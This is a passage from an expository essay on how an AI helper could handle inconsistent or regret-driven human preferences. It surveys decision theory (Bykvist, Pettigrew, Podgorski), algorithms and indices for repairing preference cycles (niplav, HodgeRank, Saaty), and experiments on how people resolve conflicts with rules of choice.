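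### Judging a life while living it

Bykvist's own solution is to count only how a person feels about each life while she is leading it, and to ignore how she would have felt about a life she never led. In the banana table, this removes the two good verdicts and leaves the two bad ones, which may not be equally bad.

Bykvist uses an example to show that the principle has a surprising consequence. In the example, a positive number means that the person favors a life, a negative number means that she disfavors it, and zero means that she is neutral.

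| Which life she leads | How she feels about life 1 | How she feels about life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Life 2 | 8 | 6 |

A person might prefer life 1 to life 2 whichever one she leads, yet feel neutral about life 1 while living it and positive about life 2 while living that. Given her preference, it seems obvious that life 1 is better for her. But life 1 can't be better if her feelings about the life she is living determine how good it is. Bykvist concludes that we should give up the idea that preferences between two lives determine which is better.

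Pettigrew has a simpler example that makes this easier to believe. A laboratory cafeteria offers a diner two menus. The first is a pill that makes him love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, followed by the sorbet. The second is a pill that makes him hate both, though chocolate slightly less, followed by the chocolate. After either menu he would prefer chocolate, but he should obviously choose the first menu, because he will love what he gets.

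Pettigrew's general rule gives a say to the person's past and present selves as well. He treats a person as something like a corporation made up of successive selves, with the present one as its chief executive. For each possible future, every self that exists in it rates that future, and the chooser takes a weighted average:

value of a future = (weight of self 1 × its rating) + (weight of self 2 × its rating) + …

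If the outcome is uncertain, the chooser also averages over the possible outcomes, weighting each by how likely she now thinks it is. Pettigrew suggests that a self may deserve more weight if it made sacrifices that benefit her present self, shares more memories and other mental features with her present self, or shares more of her present values.

Self-frustrating choices pose no special difficulty on this account, because the calculation doesn't include the later self's opinion of the option not chosen. An AI would still need the weights, and two reasonable people could set them differently.

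### What the size of the regrets can settle

Another approach is to choose the option that would cause less regret. Suppose the woman's regret would be 5 if she went without a banana and 1 if she got one. She is still muddled, since she would object either way, but if only regret matters, giving her the banana is better. If both regrets are 5, regret doesn't favor either option.

Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory* describes a traveler trying to avoid Death, who can predict almost perfectly which city the traveler will choose. Wherever he goes, he therefore expects to wish he were somewhere else. Suppose that if he stays home in Aleppo, he values dying there among friends at 100 and escaping to Damascus at 1,000. If he goes to Damascus, he values dying there at 0 and having stayed safely in Aleppo at 1,100. He would regret staying by 900 and leaving by 1,100, so he should stay. This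 seems sensible, and it doesn't require estimating which city he is likely to choose.

A regret measures only the gap between two ratings, and an illustrative set of ratings shows how much this can leave out.

| | If she gets a banana | If she goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Her rating of what happened | −4 | 2 |
| Her rating of the alternative | −3 | 7 |
| Her regret | 1 | 5 |

The regrets are still 1 and 5, which favors giving the banana. But a woman who gets it is miserable (−4), while a woman who goes without is fairly content (2), even though she knows how much better things could have been. Bykvist's principle therefore favors withholding it.

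Pettigrew's rule also requires her present ratings. Suppose that she now rates getting a banana at 4 and going without at 0, that only her present and later selves count, and that their weights are the same in both futures. If each self gets half the weight, a banana scores (4 − 4) / 2 = 0 and going without scores (0 + 2) / 2 = 1, so the AI should withhold the banana. If her present self gets more than 60% of the weight, the AI should give it to her. This assumes that the AI can put two possible versions of her on a single scale, and Pettigrew notes that some philosophers deny this can be done. The AI could at least watch what happens on different days with bananas, but it can't do that with a marriage.

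Comparing margins is more dangerous when the choice is self-reinforcing. The equivalent rule would favor the career whose later self would be most glad not to have taken the other, so an AI could improve its score by turning the person into a fiddler who despises universities. Podgorski mentions a modest revision that avoids this by allowing either option when each would look right after the person had chosen it, and comparing margins only when neither would. This is safer, but it doesn't tell the AI which career to choose.

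### Leaving the banana within reach

In the simplest case, a third option removes the conflict. If the woman objects to someone handing her a banana and also to having none in the house, the AI can leave one on the counter.

But if having a banana puts her off and not having one makes her want it, leaving bananas on the counter won't spare her regret, because she will regret her choice whether she eats one or not. The compromise only means that she makes the mistake instead of the AI. That may have some value, since people often mind their own mistakes less than other people's. The bananas on the counter might also create a third version of her, who resents the temptation. The AI would have to find out what that version thinks before it could call the compromise a solution.

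Adding options also causes trouble for weighing regrets. Ralph Wedgwood proposes comparing each outcome with a benchmark, such as the average rating that the person who ends up with that outcome gives to all the options. Podgorski shows that adding an option nobody should take can then reverse the recommendation.

Suppose the woman with a banana rates it at −1 and having none at 0, while the woman without one rates having none at 0 and a banana at 5. The regrets are again 1 and 5. Getting a banana falls 0.5 short of its benchmark and going without falls 2.5 short, so the AI should give her one. Now add the option of a rotten banana, which the first woman rates at −2 and the second at −8. The benchmarks, which are the averages of each woman's ratings, are now both −1. Getting the good banana now only matches its benchmark, while going without exceeds its benchmark by 1. Adding the rotten banana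 as an option therefore means that the AI should withhold the good one.

Podgorski proposes comparing the options in pairs, as in a tournament, and deciding by the overall results. This is a sensible response to the rotten banana example, but it doesn't break a tie between two regrets of 5.

### Going by what she wants now

The remaining option is to follow the person's wishes at the time of the choice. This is appealing because she already exists, while the AI's decision determines which of her later selves will exist.

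Pettigrew's example of Deborah, adapted from Elizabeth Harman, shows how important present wishes can be. Deborah can try for a baby now, while she has a virus that would give the child a very high risk of aggressive cancer at around forty, or wait three months until the risk has gone. Whichever she does, she will love her child and be equally glad that she had that child and not another, but now she strongly prefers to wait. Pettigrew thinks this preference is enough to make waiting the right choice, and that seems correct. An AI that considered only her later gratitude would miss her present preference, which is the only thing that distinguishes the options.

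Present wishes can also lead someone into a life he hates. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His AI could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. An AI that kept serving his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write, however miserable he became. Carroll and colleagues place Yudkowsky's proposal among those that judge everything by one privileged set of preferences, and they point out that even this approach can produce a person who no longer holds those preferences.

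If the AI instead kept asking what the person wants now and acting on the answer, it would bring the banana-eater a banana and take it away over and over, because she wants one only when she doesn't have it. To stop this, the AI would have to stick to one of her wishes for a while after she changed her mind. An afternoon would probably be long enough for a banana, but nobody could sensibly hold the bachelor to his present view of marriage for the rest of his life.

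## Measuring and repairing inconsistent preferences

Preference cycles are easier to work with than wishes that reverse once granted. Researchers in several fields have found ways to measure how far a set of preferences is from a consistent ranking, and to repair the set by changing it as little as possible to make it consistent. The mathematics is well developed, but it is much less clear that the repaired ranking would be the person's own.

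### Preferences as arrows

Draw a dot for each option, and for every pair the person has compared, draw an arrow from the option they prefer to the other one. A preference cycle is then a loop of arrows that leads back to its start. In its simplest form, repair means reversing the smallest number of arrows that gets rid of every loop. Computer scientists call such a set of arrows a minimum feedback arc set. (They usually define it by deleting the arrows, but reversing the same arrows also works.)

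*Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer niplav, describes a program that turns inconsistent preferences into a complete ranking. The program takes a list of options and arrows pointing from preferred options to less preferred ones. In a complete ranking, every option has an arrow to everything below it. The program goes through all possible rankings, counts how many arrows someone would have to add or delete to turn the person's preferences into each one, and keeps the ranking with the lowest count.

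niplav tried it on seven options, *a* to *g*. The person prefers *b* to *c*, *c* to *e*, *e* to *f*, *f* to *g*, and *g* to *b*, which is a cycle. They also prefer *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*. Seven options have 5,040 possible rankings, and 49 of these tie for the smallest change.

Of the 49 rankings, 29 reverse the preference for *b* over *c*, but this shouldn't be treated as a majority vote. Reversing that preference puts *c* at the top of the cycle and *b* at the bottom. Since *a* only has to be above *b*, and *d* only has to be below *c*, both can then go almost anywhere, which allows many more rankings. The higher count doesn't depend on how much the person cares about *b* and *c*.

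Checking every ranking soon becomes impractical, since twenty options can be ranked in about 2.4 billion billion ways. In a longer later version, *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, niplav proves that the arrows the program deletes always form a minimum feedback arc set, so a program can look for that set first and then fill in the ranking. But niplav also shows that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This hardly matters for a person choosing among six jobs, but it could matter for an AI comparing thousands of possible futures.

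niplav's definition of consistency requires more than the absence of cycles. It comes from the standard theory of rational choice, developed by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in which a person must be able to compare any two options. The program therefore fills every gap. If someone prefers *a* to *b* and has no view about *c*, there is no cycle, but the program finds three equally close rankings, one for each place where *c* could go. It would also rank law and music for the woman who finds the two careers incomparable, although her preferences don't conflict. In a shorter summary of the work, niplav (2023) explains that this theory was a convenient choice, not an endorsement of it as the ideal of rationality.

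niplav calls the number of equally close rankings the "confusion" of a set of preferences, and has computed it for every possible arrangement of arrows among up to five options, and for random samples with six and seven.

| Number of options | Average number of equally close rankings | Share of arrangements with only one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 28% |
| 4 | 4.9 | 16% |
| 5 | 9.4 | 10% |
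| 6 (sample) | 18.1 | 6% |
| 7 (sample) | 36.4 | 4% |

The average nearly doubles with each new option, which surprised niplav. Most of these arrangements are haphazard, and a real person's preferences would probably have fewer ties. Still, an AI can't assume that learning more of someone's preferences will leave only one way to repair them.

Despite its name, confusion isn't a good measure of how muddled someone's preferences are. Suppose Clare is torn between her only two options, having lunch with her father and staying away. niplav could represent this with an arrow in each direction, which is also how niplav represents indifference, or with no arrows, which would represent incomparability. Either way, two rankings are equally close, so the confusion count is the same for Clare as for someone who doesn't care about the lunch.

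### The pizza cycle with numbers

Yudkowsky's pizza-eater prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Reversing any one of these preferences gives a consistent ranking, and each reversal puts a different topping first, as with Francene's cities. If all three preferences are equally strong, no reversal is a smaller change than the others.

Now suppose they prefer onions to pineapple with strength 4, pineapple to mushrooms with strength 3, and mushrooms to onions with strength 1. Reversing the weakest preference gives the ranking onions, pineapple, mushrooms.

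*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) takes a different approach, now usually called HodgeRank. It gives each option a score, choosing the scores to minimize the sum of squared errors between their differences and the stated strengths of preference. When someone has compared every pair, the calculation is easy: add up the margins by which an option wins, subtract the margins by which it loses, and divide by the number of options.

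- Onions: (4 − 1) / 3 = 1
- Pineapple: (3 − 4) / 3 = −1/3
- Mushrooms: (1 − 3) / 3 = −2/3

Onions come first again. But the scores account for very little of what the person said.

| Preference | Stated strength | Difference between the scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onions over pineapple | 4 | 4/3 | 8/3 |
| Pineapple over mushrooms | 3 | 1/3 | 8/3 |
| Mushrooms over onions | 1 | −5/3 | 8/3 |

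The remainder is the same in every row because it is the purely cyclic part of the preferences. The squares of the stated strengths add up to 16 + 9 + 1 = 26, and the squares of the remainders add up to about 21.3, so 82% of the squared strength is cyclic.

Another person has the same first two preferences but prefers onions to mushrooms by 6. Their scores are 10/3, −1/3 and −3, the remainder is only 1/3 in each row, and less than 1% of the squared strength is cyclic. This person has no preference cycle, and their only inconsistency is that the first two preferences, 4 and 3, imply a third of 7 rather than 6. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) makes the general point that preferences can have a cyclic component and still be transitive.

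Both people get the ranking onions, pineapple, mushrooms. If the AI kept only the ranking, their instructions would seem equally clear, even though one person is badly muddled and the other hardly is. Jiang and colleagues think a ranking should come with a "certificate of reliability", and that when the cyclic part is large, there may be no reasonable ranking to find.

The cyclic share could serve as the unit of muddle that Yudkowsky never gave. It runs from 0 to 1, like the *m* in the earlier illustration. With *m* at 0.82, a "yes" of strength 10 would shrink to about 0.3 and a "no" to about 1.8, so the AI would do very little about toppings on its own initiative. However, the share measures only cycles among the listed options. It can't be applied to Clare's two options, because a cycle needs at least three.

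The strength assigned to each preference is the least reliable part of the calculation. Jiang and colleagues had data such as viewers' one-to-five-star film ratings, and even there they list four ways to turn ratings into strengths. To measure how strongly someone prefers one pizza topping to another, an AI might ask how much they would pay to swap, or time how long they hesitate, and the two methods could easily give different numbers.

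The scale used to measure the strength of preferences can change which option wins. Suppose the strengths, in the same order as before, are 3, 4 and 1. HodgeRank scores onions at 2/3 and pineapple at 1/3, so onions win. But if each extra point on this person's scale means the preference is twice as strong, 3, 4 and 1 stand for 8, 16 and 2. Onions then score 2 and pineapple scores 8/3, so pineapple wins. Reversing the weakest preference would put onions first on either scale, so the AI's choice of method can also change the result, even though the person's answers stay the same.

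### What the smallest repair keeps

Repair does preserve a consistent preference for one group of options over another. niplav proves that if the pizza-eater prefers each of the three toppings to both green peppers and anchovies, no smallest repair will move peppers or anchovies above any of the three. HodgeRank seems to have the same property, though niplav has not proved it. niplav found no exception in any arrangement of up to five options, or in random samples with up to thirteen. Jiang and colleagues expect something similar when a large group of gourmets rank foods. The gourmets' combined preferences might be circular among caviar, foie gras and truffles, and among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, but nearly all of them might prefer anything in the first group to anything in the second.

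A single firm preference has no such protection. niplav gives an abstract example with four options, which could be a woman's possible plans for the weekend. She would rather go skiing than see a film or visit a museum, and she would rather do either of those than sit with a sick friend. But she would choose the friend over skiing, because she would be ashamed to leave him alone while she enjoyed herself.

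Her preferences contain two loops, one through the film and one through the museum, and both include her preference for the friend over skiing. Reversing that preference breaks both loops, while keeping it would mean reversing two others. The smallest repair therefore ranks skiing first and the sick friend last.

This is the wrong result if her loyalty to the friend is what she cares about most. Adding a concert that she ranks alongside the film and the museum makes the problem worse. It creates another loop containing the same preference, so keeping her loyalty would then take three reversals, even though the concert is no evidence of how much the friend matters to her. An AI could give loyalty more weight, but it would need a reason other than the number of arrows.

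The AI could try to keep a list of repairs in which every consistent part of her preferences survives at least once. niplav proves that such a list can grow exponentially. Suppose someone has twenty cycles like the pizza one, each about a different kind of thing, and prefers everything of one kind to everything of the next. Her preferences then have about 3.5 billion smallest repairs. Each repair keeps only two of the three preferences in each cycle, so the list would need more than 3,300 rankings to preserve every combination of one preference from each cycle.

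### Indices and their cut-offs

Decision analysts have measured inconsistency for much longer. *An Overview and Comparison of Axiomatization Structures Regarding Inconsistency Indices' Properties* (2024) traces the first index to Kendall and Smith, who in 1940 counted the groups of three options that form a cycle. Most later indices use ratios instead, because of Thomas Saaty's popular Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which a judge says how many times better one option is than another.

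Ratios are consistent when they multiply correctly. If onions are twice as good as pineapple, and pineapple is three times as good as mushrooms, then onions should be six times as good as mushrooms. Saaty puts all the ratios in a table and computes the table's largest eigenvalue, λ, which equals the number of options *n* when every ratio fits and is larger otherwise. His consistency index is

CI = (λ − *n*) / (*n* − 1)

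For three options, λ is 1 + *p*^(1/3) + *p*^(−1/3), where *p* is the product of the ratios around the loop. Suppose the pizza-eater rates onions 4 times as good as pineapple, pineapple 3 times as good as mushrooms, and mushrooms twice as good as onions. The product is 24, λ is about 4.23, and the index is about 0.62. Saaty then divides the index by the average index of tables filled in at random, which he put at 0.58 for three options. The result, the consistency ratio, is about 1.06, which means these answers are slightly less consistent than random ones are on average.

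By convention, a ratio above 0.1 is too high. *Size independence of consistency index for pairwise comparison matrices* (2026) notes that Saaty first applied the 0.1 limit to the index, without a theoretical basis, and later moved it to the ratio. Other researchers have challenged the limit, but *An Overview and Comparison of Axiomatization Structures Regarding Inconsistency Indices' Properties* points out that without one, people have no guidance on when to revise or accept their judgments. An AI that discounted muddled wishes would have the same problem of deciding how much inconsistency to accept.

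The ratio also doesn't test for preference cycles. If the pizza-eater rates each topping 1.3 times as good as the next one in the cycle, the ratio is only about 0.06, so the cycle passes. If someone else rates onions 3 times as good as either pineapple or mushrooms, and pineapple 3 times as good as mushrooms, their ranking is clear, but their ratio is about 0.12, so they fail.

For an AI helper, the step after a failed consistency check is more useful than the 0.1 threshold. *Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (2015) explains that the decision maker, not the analyst, has to revise the judgments. *On reducing inconsistency of pairwise comparison matrices below an acceptance threshold* (2013) gives a way to find the smallest number of entries that would have to change to pass, and recommends using it in software that reviews the comparisons with the decision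 maker. Furtado and Johnson (2025), in *Completions of pairwise comparison data that minimize the triad measure of inconsistency*, measure inconsistency by the largest product around any loop of three, and their method can also reduce it with few changes. Software like this can show the pizza-eater which answer to reconsider, and they can still change a different one.

Economists usually have records of purchases rather than ratings, and they have indices for measuring consistency in these too. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of a person's choices that fits a single ranking. For one round of the pizza cycle it is two-thirds, because leaving out any one of the three choices makes the other two consistent. The index counts every choice equally, whether trivial or important.

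Afriat's index uses prices to measure consistency. Suppose a shopper spends $10 on basket A when she could have had basket B for $9, and on another day spends $10 on B when she could have had A for $8. Each purchase suggests that she prefers what she bought, so the two contradict each other. If we ignore savings of up to 10%, the first purchase no longer counts as evidence that she prefers A, and the contradiction disappears. Her index is therefore 0.9, where 1 means full consistency. The index has a clearer meaning than Saaty's ratio because it puts an upper bound on how much money her inconsistency could be wasting. But it works only for things with prices, so an AI couldn't use it for a choice between a family and the sea.

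### How often a measured cycle is real

Before an AI repairs a cycle in someone's preferences, it should check that there is one. Two well-known experiments suggest that people sometimes have them. In 1954 Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off, the second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. In each pair, one partner is better in two of the three respects, and these two-to-one wins form a cycle. Seventeen students chose in a cycle, all in that direction. Careless mistakes would probably have produced some cycles in the other direction.

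Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment used five gambles. The first gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5, and each of the others added 1 in 24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize, so the last gave an 11 in 24 chance of $4. Tversky showed the chances as parts of a disc. The difference in chance was hard to see between neighboring gambles, so people tended to choose the larger prize. It was obvious between the first and the last, and many switched to the better chance. Participants made each choice twenty times, so a single slip can't explain the results. But Tversky had picked the eight people in the main experiment from a group of eighteen because they seemed likely to show the pattern.

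Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that this kind of evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers had often confused cyclic preferences with preferences that vary. Suppose the pizza-eater has a consistent ranking every evening, but the ranking depends on their mood. On a third of evenings they rank onions first, then pineapple, then mushrooms. On another third the order is pineapple, mushrooms, onions, and on the rest it is mushrooms, onions, pineapple. Over a month they will choose onions over pineapple, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions, each two times in three. Their majority choices form a cycle, although their preferences were not cyclic on any evening.

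Regenwetter and his colleagues used a test that takes account of this. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle. So if someone always has some consistent ranking, however often it changes, then

P(onions over pineapple) + P(pineapple over mushrooms) + P(mushrooms over onions) ≤ 2

where P is the share of occasions on which the person makes that choice. The moody pizza-eater scores exactly 2. Someone with a real cycle who answers wrongly one time in ten scores 2.7. Regenwetter and his colleagues repeated Tversky's experiment with new participants and found that the choices of nearly all of them were compatible with changing but consistent rankings. Passing the test doesn't prove that someone has no cycle, since a person with cyclic preferences who made enough mistakes would pass too. But it removes much of the reason for thinking that cycles are common.

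An AI that recorded only the moody pizza-eater's majority choices would find a cycle of three equally strong preferences and try to repair it. Any ranking it chose would be wrong on two evenings out of three. Yudkowsky would call this spread rather than muddle, and the AI only needs to find out what the person feels like eating tonight.

Preferences can also seem to form a cycle when the options are described without their circumstances. *Consistencies as meta preferences*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes someone who keeps paying for taxis between Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose. The trips make sense if the person lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose, even though they look like a money pump. The person is choosing among options like "San Francisco on a working day", rather than just among three cities, and their preferences among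 those options form no cycle.

Noting the circumstances also helps with the banana-eater. If the AI records whether she has a banana each time she states a wish, it can see that her preferences don't form a loop it could repair by reversing one of them.

The same move can explain away any cycle. If "onions instead of pineapple" and "onions instead of mushrooms" count as different options, the pizza cycle disappears. niplav makes the related point that any behavior is compatible with the standard theory if the options are whole histories of the universe. The AI therefore has to decide which differences matter to the person. Most people care whether it is a working day when they pay for a taxi into San Francisco, but few would say that onions taste better because the alternative was pineapple.

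### Repairs that use more than the arrows

A reader of niplav's 2022 post commented that repairing a conflict should take some account of a person's meta-preferences (preferences about their own preferences), not simply make the smallest change. The reader suggested, for example, that deleting an arrow might count 1.5 times as much as adding one.

That particular penalty would make no difference, as niplav's later proof shows. Every repair has to end with a complete ranking, so a repair that deletes more arrows also has to add more. The repairs with the fewest deletions therefore still have the lowest total penalty, whatever fixed penalties are set for deleting and adding an arrow. Penalizing changes to some preferences more than others would make a difference, and would help the woman with the sick friend, but someone has to decide the penalties.

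*An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) replaces the charges with a ranking of the preferences by importance. Its method is for someone who already ranks their options and must accept a new preference that conflicts with that ranking. The method keeps the new preference and every old preference that isn't part of the conflict. It then goes through the remaining old preferences, one level of importance at a time, and restores each level unless that would create a cycle.

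Suppose a woman ranks onions above pineapple, pineapple above mushrooms, and mushrooms above green peppers. She then accepts that she should prefer mushrooms to onions, because onions make her ill. Green peppers stay last, since they play no part in the conflict. If preferring onions to pineapple matters more to her than preferring pineapple to mushrooms, her top three become mushrooms, onions, pineapple. If it matters less, they become pineapple, mushrooms, onions. If the two preferences matter equally, the method gives up both and leaves pineapple with no fixed place among the top three, which may be inconvenient for an AI but avoids inventing an answer.

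Haret and Wallner support the method with postulates, which are conditions that any reasonable revision should meet. One postulate allows the result to contain only the new preference, the old direct comparisons, and whatever follows from them. Another requires everything outside the conflict to be kept. They prove that any method satisfying the full set revises as if the old comparisons were ranked by importance. They want only to ensure that the person revises coherently, and don't claim to know what the ranking should be.

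They cite Frankfurt's second-order volitions as an example of a new preference that takes priority over an old one. This fits the unwilling addict, whose wish to stay off the drug has authority over his craving. It doesn't fit Clare, who has two opposed wishes about what should move her. Neither has authority over the other, so the method has no overriding preference to start from.

Rules about which preference to trust can also conflict. Bienvenu, Bourgaux and colleagues (2025), in *A Rule-Based Approach to Specifying Preferences over Conflicting Facts*, study this in databases that contain contradictory facts. One of their rules favors the more recent fact. Another keeps "full professor" when a database lists someone as both an associate professor and a full professor, because promotion goes in that direction. Such rules can produce a cycle of priorities, so Bienvenu and colleagues look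 for ways to tell in advance whether a set of rules could do this, and for techniques to remove any cycles that still arise.

Wishes would raise the same difficulty as facts in a database, though the two differ. An AI might reasonably trust a person's recent preferences over old ones, and their considered preferences over hasty ones. But these rules would conflict for someone who decided last year, after a month's thought, to stay near her family, and who announced on impulse yesterday that she was going to sea. The AI would then have no way to choose between her two preferences.

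A sensible rule for resolving conflicts can also settle questions nobody meant it to settle. Staworko, Chomicki and Marcinkowski (2012), in *Prioritized Repairing and Consistent Query Answering in Relational Databases*, describe records in which three managers each appear in two posts at different salaries. The user keeps the record with the higher salary for each person, assuming that nobody takes a pay cut when they move. Applying this rule to all three people also decides which of two rivals runs a department, though the user expressed no view about conflicts between different people. Staworko and colleagues accept that someone might find the rule an insufficient reason to choose one rival over the other. Similarly, a rule that resolved conflicts in a woman's wishes about her career could also decide which city she lives in.

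Stuart Armstrong's more ambitious 2019 research agenda aims to synthesize a person's preferences into one utility function. He and Sören Mindermann had shown the year before that what someone wants can't be inferred from behavior alone, because any action can be explained by either a preference for it or a bias. Armstrong therefore starts from what people think. When someone imagines two situations and judges one to be better, they reveal what he calls a partial preference, which covers only the few features they were thinking about. The AI would collect many of these, give each a weight, and combine them.

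The process also takes the person's meta-preferences into account. Someone's wish to be less greedy can lower the weight of their greedy preferences, and their views about how the whole process should work can affect the process. In the pizza case with strengths of 4, 3 and 1, suppose the person wishes that health counted for more in what they eat, and this raises their preference for mushrooms over onions from 1 to 5. The weakest preference in the loop is then pineapple over mushrooms, and reversing it puts mushrooms first. HodgeRank also ranks mushrooms first, with a score of 2/3 for mushrooms and −1/3 for each of the others.

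This is a better reason to change someone's favorite than a count of arrows, because it comes from the person. But the AI still has to decide that a wish about health is worth four extra points. If it were worth two, the preference for mushrooms over onions would have a strength of 3, tied for weakest, and there would no longer be a single smallest repair. Armstrong accepts that a process like this contains many choices that nobody can fully justify. He aims for an adequate result that avoids disaster, rather than the one true account of what a person wants.

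Armstrong's approach would also give an answer for Clare, since the AI can weigh her two higher-order wishes like any others. If it gave her wish to make peace a weight of 51 and her wish to stay loyal to her mother a weight of 49, the synthesis would favor lunch. On Frankfurt's view, the AI would then be forming her will for her, with more information than a friend would have.

People may want consistency to different degrees. *Consistencies as meta preferences* treats it as one preference among a person's others, not as a rule that overrides them. Francene wants to stop wasting money on tickets, so she has a good reason to accept some repair. A pizza-eater who orders once a week and never pays to swap toppings loses nothing by having circular preferences. If the AI told them that the smallest repair was to stop preferring mushrooms to onions, they could fairly reply that they like mushrooms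 better and see no reason to stop.

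## Asking the person to settle the conflict

The pizza-eater can only defend their liking for mushrooms if somebody asks about it. An AI could show them that their three preferences run in a circle and let them change one or leave all three alone, instead of using an algorithm to choose a repair.

In 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais put some imaginary gambles to Leonard Savage, an American statistician. Savage's answers broke a principle of his own theory of rational choice. He thought it over, changed his answers and later wrote that he had corrected an error. Allais thought the original answers were reasonable. Experimenters have since put similar conflicts to more than a thousand people to see whether they side with Savage or Allais.

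### How to put the conflict to someone

Anyone who asks a person to settle a conflict has to decide what to show them. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, confronted people only with their own statements. They asked participants which of six general rules of choice they wanted to follow. One was transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. A rule that a participant accepted might later make a choice for them with real money at stake. Participants then chose between small gambles of a kind that often leads people to break these rules. Whenever someone broke a rule they had accepted, a screen showed the rule beside the choices that broke it.

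An AI could show the pizza-eater their three preferences in the same way. But it should present transitivity as their own standard only if they have accepted it, because otherwise it has already taken a side.

The wording can also affect how people settle the conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck told people that the rule would have chosen differently than they had. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, thought this procedure was still biased towards the rules, partly because it also told people that their choices were inconsistent with the rule. Their own version called the rules "choice assistants" and only reminded people what they had chosen and what the assistant would have chosen.

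In both experiments, people could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Leaving everything as it was is a reasonable answer for a person to give, even though an algorithm that has to return a ranking can't accept it. If Clare says she wants both to make peace with her father and to stay away, the AI should record that as her answer, not as a failure to reply.

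Knowing when to stop asking is harder. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave people one chance to resolve each conflict, even though resolving it might create a new conflict with another rule they had accepted. An AI could follow up on the new conflict, but people get tired. In the main experiment, participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time a given rule came up and 40% the last time, a difference that could be chance. In another version, participants had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves, so they accepted more rules and had more conflicts to go through. The unresolved share in that version rose from 33% to 65%. An AI that kept asking until someone was consistent might end up measuring their patience instead of what they want. It could reasonably stop once the person had given the same answer to two differently worded explanations, or had asked it to stop.

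A simulated person could start fresh each time, so the AI could try fifty explanations without tiring anyone. But it would first have to check that the simulation gave the same answers the real person had already given.

### What people did when they saw the conflict

In "Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?" (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used the kind of problem that Savage had changed his mind about. A draw picks one of 100 tickets. The safe option pays $10 on every ticket. The risky option pays $14 on tickets 1 to 20, nothing on tickets 21 to 25, and $10 on the rest. The second choice is the same, except that tickets 26 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky option in the second.

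Savage's sure-thing principle rules out this combination. In each choice, tickets 26 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person takes, so they shouldn't affect the decision. Allais would reply that only the first choice offers a certain win, and that certainty is worth something in itself.

Slovic and Tversky gave people the argument against whatever they had chosen, then asked them to choose again. Breaking the principle remained the most common pattern, but the evidence was weak because the study had only 29 people and used imaginary gambles. Herweg and colleagues credit Humphrey and Kruse with confirming the result by modern standards, in an experiment with 147 people who could win real money. At first, 60 of them broke the principle, and 32 of those switched to following it after reading Savage's argument. The other 87 followed the principle at first, and 33 of those switched to breaking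 it after reading Allais's argument. So 60 people broke the principle before reading the arguments and 61 did afterwards.

Savage's argument was somewhat more persuasive. Of the people who read it, 53% adopted his principle, while 38% of those who read Allais's argument abandoned it. Some of these people might have switched without reading anything. An AI that showed only Savage's argument, and only to people who had broken his principle, would have recorded 32 people becoming consistent and none becoming inconsistent. It could easily have concluded that reflection makes people consistent.

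Nielsen and Rehbeck's results seem more favorable to consistency. In their main experiment, with 110 people, mostly Ohio State University students, about 85% accepted each rule. As a check, they also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A", and only about 10% accepted these. They later ran a shorter online experiment with 500 people to test one rule, independence, which requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble not change which of the two a person prefers.

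| Rule that people had accepted and then broken | Number of conflicts | Left unchanged | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Transitivity alone | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% | 12% |
| The six opposites | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| The opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

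The percentages are shares of conflicts, not of people, and one person could have several conflicts. The transitivity row is closest to the pizza-eater's situation. In two-thirds of these conflicts, people changed a choice to fit the rule, which suggests that many people with a preference cycle would be glad to have it pointed out. But the row contains only 41 conflicts.

The opposite rules show how much of this may be obedience. Nobody has a good reason to follow them, yet people changed their choices to fit them in a fifth of these conflicts. Online participants treated independence and its opposite almost identically. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that online participants tend to pay less attention, and that independence is arguably the most complicated of the six rules.

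Consistency also didn't always go with better thinking. In the online experiment, people with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices to fit the independence rule in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. People with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% of cases and dropped the rule in 30%. An AI therefore shouldn't assume that someone who chooses consistency has reflected more than someone who refuses it.

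### Why a later experiment found the opposite

Herweg and colleagues tested four rules and drew their main results from 237 people in Bonn. They left out the opposite rules, which they suspected had made the real ones look more sensible. They also described the gambles so that people could see why they might want to break a rule. In one pair, both gambles offered a 20% chance of €30, but the first gave a 42% chance of €9 and the second only a 38% chance. The first seems plainly better, but in one fifth of the possible draws it paid nothing while the second paid €30. Someone who would hate to miss out in that way has a reason to take the second.

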